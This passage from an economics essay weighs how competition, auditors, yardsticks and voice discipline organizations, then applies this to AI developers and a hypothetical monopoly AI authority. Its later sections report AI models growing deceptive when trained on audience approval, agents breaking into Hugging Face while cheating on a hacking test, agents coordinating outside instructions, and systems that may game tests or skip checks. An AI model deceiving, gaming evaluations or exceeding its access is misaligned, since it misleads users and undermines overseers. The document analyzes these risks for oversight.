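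Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute Shleifer's general claim. In their model, intense competition doesn't lower the standards of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions and remain profitable. The suppliers at risk are nonprofits and those with unusually high standards. This narrows Shleifer's claim, but competition could still weaken the organizations people most want to preserve.

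### Inspectors who want customers back

New York State requires drivers to get their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do it. Because the state fixes the price of the test, a garage can't compete by charging less, but it can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail, which keeps their owners coming back for repairs.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7 percent of cars failed, a garage with one more rival passed about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger when they compared cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

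Areas with many garages could have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were near. The rules also made cheating easier on some cars than on others. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before a test, but this also resets several indicators that take time to become ready again. Cars from before the 2001 model year could pass with two indicators unready, while newer cars were allowed only one. Each additional rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

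New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They had reason to be desperate, since 40 percent of them stopped testing within a year.

This is strong evidence that competition caused some cheating, but only a small part of the total. Earlier studies of an older type of test, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Garages with no other garage within 0.2 miles were also almost as likely as those with a neighbor to be among the most lenient tenth in the state (9.6 percent compared with 10.4 percent). Even the isolated garages usually had rivals a few miles away, so the study doesn't show how a true monopoly would have behaved.

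Carmakers may have behaved similarly. Volkswagen installed devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that combined cars' actual emissions with measures of how many similar models were available to buyers, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. These buyers had not asked for cheating. They could compare prices and performance but not emissions on the road.

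### A third opinion on a company's debt

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower usually pays for the rating, but investors rely on it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a smaller agency, Fitch, grew quickly. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched investors' judgment of the bonds less closely and predicted default less well. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where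 it was high. Those figures come from one version of the estimate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew as they did elsewhere. The fault therefore probably lay with the ratings, rather than with default already being harder to predict in those industries.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that an agency stays honest to protect its future profits. Honesty pays when

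gain from a flattering rating < chance of exposure × future profit lost if exposed

Suppose an agency can gain $1 million by flattering a client, with a one-in-four chance of being found out and losing its future profit. If that profit is $10 million, the expected loss from cheating is $2.5 million, so the agency stays honest. If competition reduces the profit to $3 million, the expected loss is only $750,000, which is less than the gain from cheating.

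The formula gives a different result for an agency that nobody can replace. Such an agency would lose nothing if its dishonesty were exposed, because its clients would have to come back. It would have less need to flatter them, but if it had some other reason to be dishonest, concern for its reputation would no longer restrain it. Becker and Milbourn thought that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition. They also cite a study of insurers' ratings that is a closer comparison for an organization with no rivals. In that study, ratings became more informative when a second agency arrived.

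Their main result is also in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different method to control for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did, so the effect evidently depends on the rival.

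The effect of competition may also depend on who pays the rival. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the risk of default. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found S&P's ratings more accurate than Egan-Jones's, so Egan-Jones was not simply a better agency. It may have helped by giving investors a second rating to compare with S&P's, which made it easier to notice when S&P was too generous.

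### Bell Labs and the patents it had to share

Research can take longer to pay off than a firm with competitors can wait. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system under government regulation, is the standard example of a monopoly that did wait. Its laboratory, Bell Labs, produced the transistor in 1947, Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information in 1948 and a practical solar cell in 1954. Telephone customers had little choice but to pay for this work through their bills.

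Bell Labs is good evidence that a protected organization can do excellent long-term research, but weaker evidence that protection generally produces it, because people remember Bell Labs for being exceptional. AT&T could also suppress its researchers' inventions. Tim Wu recounts in *The Master Switch* (2010) that a Bell Labs engineer had built an answering machine by the mid-1930s, and that the company stopped the work because it feared people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded.

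In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust suit over its control of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement, a consent decree, left AT&T's telephone monopoly in place but required the company to license all its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched AT&T's patents with similar patents held by other companies and compared how much later invention built on each group. The decree produced a lasting increase in invention that built on AT&T's patents, mostly by young and small companies. The 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues puts the increase at 17 percent.

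The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that an inventor with a better telephone switch had almost nobody to sell it to except AT&T, which made its own equipment. The monopoly had paid for the original research, but its control of the market discouraged others from using that research in telecommunications. If the decree had also broken up AT&T, there might have been more invention in telephones but less research at Bell Labs, and we can't tell from the study which effect would have been larger.

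### How much competition, and how much slack?

*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, compared the profit margins of British companies from 1973 to 1994 with their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U that seemed to reconcile the two sides.

Their explanation is that competition affects leaders and laggards differently. Suppose an industry has two firms. If one is ahead, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If they are level, each earns 4 when competition is soft and 1 when it is fierce.

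| | Soft competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each firm when they are level | 4 | 1 |
| Gain to a level firm from moving ahead | 6 | 9 |
| Gain to a laggard from catching up | 4 | 1 |

Fierce competition gives firms that are level with their rivals more reason to innovate, because pulling ahead lets them escape it. It discourages laggards, because catching up would earn them little. As competition increases, level firms work harder to pull ahead, so leaders and laggards become more common, and eventually the discouraging effect outweighs the incentive to escape.

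Later studies have not found the same curve everywhere. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation in American data. Juan Correa (2012) reanalyzed the British data and found the relation was positive until the early 1980s and then disappeared, around the time the United States created a court that strengthened patents. The inverted U is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about some industries and periods.

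The inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation would be a poor defense of monopoly even if it held everywhere. The left end of the model's curve represents two firms that avoid competing with each other, not one firm alone. In the British data, innovation peaked where profit margins were about 5 percent, after allowing for the cost of capital. An organization with no rivals would normally be far to the left of that peak, where more competition means more innovation.

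Innovation may follow a similar curve as slack inside an organization increases. Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies for *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996). They asked managers how much output would suffer if a tenth of the staff's time went to unrelated work, or if the budget fell by a tenth. Departments that could easily absorb the loss counted as having a lot of slack. Departments with a moderate amount had adopted the most valuable innovations. Nohria and Gulati argued that people need some slack to experiment, but with too much they don't drop experiments that fail.

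The managers judged their own departments at a single point in time, and the more innovative departments may have attracted larger budgets rather than become innovative because of them. Both companies had competitors, which presumably limited how much slack any department could keep. The survey suggests that removing all slack would be a mistake, but a monopoly is more likely to have too much.

### Language models that learn to please an audience

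El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each played by another model, chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

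A separate model then checked new messages for misconduct. The table shows the results of the second version.

| Misconduct | Qwen before, % | Qwen after, % | Llama before, % | Llama after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
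| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one post about a bombing, the trained model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. Real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions 56 percent of the time, so the training worked on people as well as on other models.

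El and Zou's abstract reports relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation in Qwen's posts, which was a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Qwen made false claims in only about four more sales pitches per 1,024, and it barely improved at selling. El and Zou also tested a simulated audience described by age, income and education instead of by biography. False sales claims and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

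The experiment is also weaker evidence about rivalry than its framing suggests. The two messages the audience compared during training came from the same model. A developer with no competitors could train on approval in the same way and would presumably get the same result, because the training rewarded the model for what the audience liked and didn't penalize it for what the audience couldn't check.

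Later experiments mostly support the view that rewards affect deception, but not that deception always helps the deceiver. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that AI agents that bargained harder for their own gain also deceived more, though nobody had rewarded deception. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents lied more when they were allowed to deceive, but this did not help them win. Strong models of one type won 80 percent of the time when their instructions did not mention deception and 66 percent when the instructions allowed it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change after brief reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards as it acts, but training the model towards honesty made it lie less often.

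### A promise that depended on the competition

AI companies are under competitive pressure. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

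This looks like Shleifer's mechanism, since pausing is easier for a company far ahead than for one that would lose its place. It could also have happened without any weakening of values, because a company that cares only about how safe the world is may conclude that pausing alone would achieve little if its rivals carried on. Either way, competition made the commitment conditional, and the wish to avoid that pressure is part of the case for centralizing AI.

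One company's change of policy can't show how much competition weakens caution in general. A monopoly would not have had this reason to drop the promise. But if it had dropped the promise for a worse reason, such as impatience or a minister's wish for quick results, its customers could not have switched to a rival.

### Values that customers can see

English hospitals and the New York garages that test car emissions both compete without setting their own prices. Competition improved the hospitals, but it led the garages to pass cars that should have failed. Patients and the government both want patients to survive. Car owners want to pass even if their cars pollute, and the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage.

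Price's equation describes both cases if z stands for an organization's honesty instead of its productivity. Selection then raises average honesty only if the honest organizations grow faster. Bennett and colleagues found that failing a test made a driver 11 percent less likely to return the next year. A garage that failed five more cars in every hundred would therefore lose at most about half a customer per hundred. Selection against strict garages would lower average honesty slowly, but it would do so every year, and owners who saw it coming could relax their standards sooner.

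Customers who want honesty can't reward it if they can't recognize it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which an expert knows what a customer needs and the customer doesn't, as with a mechanic or a doctor. The AI customers bought when the price was low enough and ignored whether the expert stood to gain by cheating them. Repeated dealings did not make the experts honest. Telling the experts to care about fairness or the total benefit to both sides nearly eliminated the dishonesty, so in this simulation the experts' aims protected customers better than the market did.

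Competition therefore protects a value only where the people who choose between organizations can see it and are willing to pay for it. Where they can't or won't, competition can cause drift, as each organization gives up a little honesty or patience to keep up with the others. Removing the rivals would stop that kind of drift, but it would also remove the check on values that customers do notice and pay for. Whoever controlled the organization would then decide which values it kept. A founder who cared about honesty could keep it without losing customers to less honest rivals, but her successor could also abandon it without losing them.

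## What can discipline an organization that has no rivals?

When customers can't leave, somebody else has to notice that an organization is getting worse and have the power to intervene. Governments have compared monopolies with one another, threatened to replace them, sent in auditors and listened to complaints from users. Each method has worked somewhere, but each relies on something the monopoly doesn't control, such as a comparable firm, a court or a successor ready to take over.

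### Paying each monopoly what the others spend

A monopoly has little reason to cut costs if its regulator lets it charge whatever its service costs. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes basing each local monopoly's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

Suppose three ferries run on similar rivers, each carrying 900 passengers a week at a cost of $10.70 per passenger. If each owner's fare is set to her own cost, an owner who saves 50 cents per passenger has to lower her fare by 50 cents and gains nothing. Under Shleifer's scheme, her fare is the average cost of the other two ferries. If she cuts her cost to $10.20, she still charges $10.70 and gains $450 a week. The other two fares fall to $10.45, so their owners each lose $225 a week until they cut their costs too.

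More generally, a firm in the scheme earns

profit = (p − c) × q − R(c) + T

Here c is the firm's cost per unit, q is the number of units it sells and R(c) is what it spends to lower its unit cost to c. The regulator sets the price p at the average unit cost of the other firms and pays it a fixed sum T equal to their average spending on cost reduction. The firm can't influence p, T or q, so each dollar it takes off its unit cost earns it q dollars. The saving is worth the same amount to the community, so the firm spends the right amount on cutting costs. If all the firms are alike, they end up with the same cost and break even.

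Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, so a ferry on a faster river need not be penalized for the extra costs the river causes. He also warned that the regulator must be willing to let a firm with high costs go bankrupt, since a firm that expects to be rescued has no reason to cut its costs.

The owners could also agree to leave their costs at $10.70. Each would be tempted to break the agreement to gain $450 a week, but with only three ferries and published costs, the others would soon know who had done it. If one company bought all three ferries, it would not need an agreement. Britain has special rules on mergers between water companies partly because each merger leaves the regulator with fewer firms to compare.

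The record of such schemes is mixed. *Yardsticks on the Road* (Dag Morten Dalen and Andrés Gómez-Lobo, 2003) followed Norwegian bus companies for eleven years and found that contracts of this type significantly reduced operating costs. Norway also regulates its electricity networks partly by comparison. For many years, 60 percent of a network's allowed revenue depended on a standard derived from other networks and 40 percent on its own costs, so a company that saved 1 krone eventually kept about 0.6 krone.

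Results were weaker in the water industry of England and Wales, which the government privatized as regional monopolies in 1989. David Saal, David Parker and Thomas Weyman-Jones (2007) found that the best methods improved faster after privatization, but overall productivity grew no faster than before because many companies failed to keep up. This may be partly because the regulator, Ofwat, set generous price limits at first. Ofwat's comparisons between companies also did not prevent failures that many of them shared. In 2025, after public anger over sewage spills and the heavy debts of Thames Water, the government said it would abolish Ofwat.

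Comparing firms' costs can also encourage them to save on things nobody compares. Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, switched in 1983 to paying hospitals a fixed price for each type of case, which Shleifer considered very similar to his scheme. Hospitals began sending patients home sooner. Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues (1990) found that the share of patients who went home in unstable condition rose from 10 to 15 percent, although a companion study found no rise in deaths.

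An organization with no peers can still compare its own parts if they do similar work. China's government has ranked provinces and cities by their growth and output. The Soviet Union, which relied on specialized ministries, seems to have had no such contest, perhaps because the steel ministry's results are a poor benchmark for the mining ministry's. But the people being ranked often supply the figures. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local officials had falsified fiscal data for several years. Internal comparisons also fail to detect the center's own mistakes.

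### A successor who is ready

A threat to replace a monopoly is credible only if replacing it would be worth the cost. Suppose a new ferry, a new crew and some weeks without service would cost the county $200,000, and the county looks ten years ahead. It will tolerate up to $20,000 of waste a year. The owner who wastes $450 a week, or $23,400 a year, risks being replaced, but once she cuts the waste to $20,000, the threat gives her no reason to cut further.

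The limit on waste can also rise. If the owner becomes the only person who knows the river's shifting sandbanks, replacing her may cost $400,000, and the county will tolerate twice as much waste. An organization that becomes harder to replace can therefore grow more wasteful without its managers ever risking their jobs.

Petrobras became more productive when Brazil merely allowed rivals to enter, although other changes may explain much of its gain. American cable television is a more discouraging case. In 1968 Harold Demsetz had suggested that firms could compete by bidding for the right to be a monopoly. Oliver Williamson (1976) studied what happened when Oakland, California, awarded a cable franchise this way. The winner fell behind on construction and asked for easier terms, and the city largely gave in because starting again would have meant further delay. Mark Zupan later found that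 cities almost never replaced the existing company when a franchise came up for renewal.

The British government replaced the private operators of the East Coast railway in 2009 and again in 2018. It could do so because it had a state company to take over, and the operators owned neither the track nor most of the trains. The trains kept running under new management, largely with the same staff. But both operators were in financial trouble that was obvious from their accounts. The threat of replacement protects less against a decline that the incumbent can hide, or against an incumbent that helps choose the people with the power to replace it.

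### What auditors change

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. A project normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit, but some randomly chosen villages learned beforehand that their projects would certainly be audited. Independent engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what they should have cost. The certain audits reduced missing spending from about 28 to about 20 percent of the total.

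A calculation suggests why the audits reduced theft but did not stop it. Suppose an official can steal $1,000, the penalty is $5,000, and auditors can prove the theft 30 percent of the time. With a 4 percent chance of an audit, his expected penalty is only $60. If an audit is certain, the expected penalty rises to $1,500 and stealing no longer pays. But if auditors could prove the theft only 10 percent of the time, the expected penalty would be $500 even with a certain audit, and he would still steal. Olken also found that officials facing audits gave more project jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to punish.

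Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money, and some have been chosen more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was about 8 percent lower in the municipalities audited before. The earlier audits had also raised the chance of later legal action by about 20 percent, and Avis and his colleagues concluded that fear of legal penalties, rather than fear of losing elections, explained most of the improvement.

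The Indonesian effect was proportionally larger than the Brazilian one. The 8-percentage-point reduction Olken found was nearly a third of the missing money, while the Brazilian reduction was 8 percent of existing corruption. One likely reason is that the Indonesian officials knew auditors were coming, while Brazilian mayors knew only that auditors might return.

Auditors in both countries came from the central government and didn't need the approval of the people they checked. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much such independence matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. In the experiment, a random group of factories instead had auditors assigned to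 them. The assigned auditors were paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed all these things at once, so it can't show whether choosing the auditor matters more than paying him. But it is strong evidence that an auditor who depends on the organization can be nearly useless to everyone else. It also suggests that a monopoly would need outsiders to appoint the auditor and impose a penalty. A free press helps too. In an earlier study of the Brazilian lotteries, Ferraz and Finan found that voters punished corrupt mayors more severely where local radio stations could report the results.

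### Who is left to complain

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization declines, its customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Economists had paid most attention to exit, but he argued that a little exit can be worse than none.

Suppose 50 of the ferry's 900 passengers write to the county whenever the boat is late. They are in a hurry, so when a toll bridge opens, only they switch to it. The owner loses about 6 percent of her fares and nearly all of the complaints. If she prefers a quiet life to the lost fares, she is better off, while the remaining 850 passengers get worse service. Hirschman called such an organization a lazy monopoly, because limited competition relieves it of its most troublesome customers.

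Albert Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which carried peanuts badly over long distances even though trucks competed with them. The shippers who cared most about reliability switched to trucks. Their departure didn't frighten the managers, because the public treasury covered the railways' losses, and it left no one to press for reform.

This observation came from one country and was not a test. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola (2006) later found that after Chile gave parents vouchers for private schools, stronger pupils tended to leave the public schools, and average results did not improve. This fits Hirschman's prediction about who leaves but doesn't show that the public schools suffered from a lack of complaints. The English hospitals improved when patients had more choice, which is evidence against treating his argument as a general rule. It applies best where managers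 lose little when people leave.

A complete monopoly at least keeps its most demanding customers, who could complain. But complaining takes effort and everybody shares the benefit, so each person may leave it to somebody else. In another part of his experiment, Olken encouraged villagers to monitor the roads, for example by inviting them to meetings where officials had to account for the money. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending. An unpaid worker has a strong reason to speak up, while no villager gains much personally from checking the gravel.

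Officials must also have something to lose by ignoring complaints. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) found that Indian state governments responded more generously to crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers. The press told voters what had happened, and elections gave politicians a reason to care. Both were independent of the government people were complaining about.

### Who checks AI developers in late 2026?

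AI developers still have rivals, but several of these substitutes for competition are beginning to appear. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which developers are to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

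Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. Some other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

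On November 16, OpenAI named METR and the research organizations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce acknowledges that this is not "employee-like" access.

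Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six that would work for four months. OpenAI employees need the company's approval before they can have substantive conversations with the team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the project but said it was not what Altman had promised. He also thought Goodfire's part closely resembled contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

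| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, though AI companies give it free use of their models | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR, under terms at an early stage |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing and workspace | Findings on released models, with redactions |

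Accenture's position is closest to the auditors' in Gujarat, whom the factories hired themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. METR is better protected because it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. In August METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive losing access to any one developer.

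Evaluators also depend on developers' consent. The pledges and the accord are voluntary, so a developer can end an arrangement or decline to renew it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and pointed to social ties between METR's staff and people at AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. But governments appoint bank supervisors, and a bank can't dismiss them. Even that independence may not be enough. Federal Reserve supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make it fix them in time.

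METR has shown that an evaluator without such authority can publish unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its researchers also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said the company's public report understated the acceleration. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, they published this in the same month that Anthropic planned to go public.

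However, outsiders can't check much of that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic didn't want to help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable in a race, but a developer without rivals wouldn't have it. Rivalry also helped bring about the checks, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's.

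Evaluators also lack a good way to measure what matters most, which is whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Olken's engineers could count the stones in a road, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that a system may have learned in training to do well on the tests. The volume of records also makes evaluation harder. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

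Employees could fill some of these gaps if they felt free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would weaken voice inside the company, whatever the reason for the firings.

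Courts and governments are the checks that developers have the least power to remove. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the leading AI companies, and California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a developer won't be able to drop them by changing its policy. But if it can choose and pay the auditor, it will have the same kind of influence over the auditor that Gujarat's factories had over theirs.

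## Which of these causes would act on a monopoly AI authority?

An outside check helps only if it acts on whatever is making the organization worse, and the cause depends partly on who does the work. People might run and staff a monopoly AI authority, as they do a ministry. They might instead make the decisions and leave most of the work to AI systems, or AI might run the authority alone. The table's entries are judgments about whether the assumption behind each cause would hold.

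| Cause | Run by people | People with AI staff | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of effort | Holds | Holds for the people; AI staff may not tire, but training can reward shortcuts | Unknown |
| Hidden information | Holds | Fails in part: people can record and repeat the AI's work, but may be unable to judge it | Holds for everyone outside |
| No yardstick | Holds | Holds: copies of one system share its faults | Holds |
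| Insiders who bargain | Holds | Weaker for ordinary staff, stronger for whoever controls the AI | Unknown |
| Guaranteed survival | Holds | Holds | Holds, perhaps for much longer |
| No selection | Holds | Holds, though trials inside the authority are cheap | Holds, with the same exception |

The economists' models best fit an authority staffed by people. Anyone who wanted the most capable AI would have to go to the authority, so it would have a large rent to spend, and its staff would have the usual reasons to spend some of that rent on themselves. The entries for AI need more argument.

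### Staff who do not get tired

Nothing suggests that writing the thousandth report of the day is more burdensome for a language model than writing the first, so AI staff would probably remove the most familiar source of slack. But developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, and such outputs are not always good work.

Suppose an authority trains AI inspectors on the marks that graders give their safety reports. Reports from full inspections average 8 out of 10, while smoother reports from inspections that skip half the checks average 8.2. Training will then strengthen the habit of skipping checks, even though no inspector was lazy. The authority could re-inspect one site in twenty and give zero to reports from inspections that skipped checks, which would lower the average for skipping to 8.2 × 0.95, or about 7.8. But that works only if the graders can recognize a skipped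 check. If the inspectors are the most capable AI there is, the graders may miss it, and there is no rival with an equally capable system that they could use to help.

Luck would be less of a problem in judging AI staff than in judging managers. A manager can't repeat a year, but an authority can give an AI system the same task 100 times and average the results. If luck has a variance of 10 in a single attempt, as in the yardstick example, its variance in the average is only 0.1. In Holmström's formula, that raises a manager's best share of output from 0.17 to 0.95. AI staff may need no pay, but the higher share reflects how much easier it becomes to tell good work from good luck. This would work only if the repeated tasks resembled the real ones and the system behaved the same way when it recognized a test.

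The people in charge could have a complete record of what their AI staff did and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. If AI ran the whole authority, the public would have the same problem.

### Copies as yardsticks

An authority with AI staff could run thousands of copies of one system and compare them with one another, but the comparison would miss any failing that all the copies share. In the yardstick model, the owner subtracts whatever two firms have in common, because she assumes that it was luck. If every copy skips the same step, an owner who compares the copies this way will subtract the omission too.

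Copies also make poor reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults independently, only 0.1 percent of faults get past all three. Three copies with the same blind spot together miss 10 percent, as many as one would alone. Even if only half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5 percent of faults get past all three, 50 times as many as with independent reviewers.

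Farrell's result about rival managers assumes that they don't collude, but copies of an AI may act alike without communicating. Agents may also communicate when nobody expects it. In one test, agents coordinated with each other outside their instructions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The authority could do better by having separate teams build different systems from different data, and by keeping old systems to compare with new ones. That would cost more, and the same leaders would still choose every team's goals.

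Copying makes selection inside the organization far easier for an AI authority than it was for the mines or the railroads. A company that finds a better method has to teach it to people one at a time. An authority could try ten methods in a day and give the best one to all its AI staff by evening, but an undetected fault would spread just as fast.

### Who could stop the work?

In Greenwood and Weiss's model, the miners' union got its share of the surplus because it could stop production. Suppose an authority produces a surplus of 100 a year, and its staff could eliminate all of it by walking out. If the leaders and staff split equally the amount a walkout would eliminate, the staff would get 50. If AI could replace the staff and still produce 90 of the 100, a walkout would eliminate only 10, and the staff would get 5. The leaders' share would rise from 50 to 95.

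AI staff would therefore protect an authority from the kind of work rules that built up in the iron mines, but they would also remove a protection against its leaders. The politicians who took money from Petrobras needed engineers to collect the bribes, and some of those engineers later testified. Employees who refuse a corrupt order, like those who refuse to let an operator change a fuse, have leverage because the work can't be done without them. Whoever writes the instructions for AI staff may not need anyone's cooperation, unless the developers have trained the AI to refuse corrupt orders.

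If AI ran the authority by itself, bargaining would depend on whether its parts had different goals. One commenter on *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an informal debate on the forum LessWrong, suspected that AI systems with different goals would combine their resources, pursue an average of those goals, and spend a fraction of a percent of the resources on checking one another. He also thought each would rather trick the others if it could. Nobody has evidence for either guess.

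### Would it rot?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks which kinds of system decay with age and which renew themselves. Software is one of his main examples of decay. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, and each change tends to make separate parts depend on one another. A program with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs, and the more pairs are linked, the more a programmer has to check before changing anything. Restructuring the program helps for a while, but eventually its owners usually throw it away and start again.

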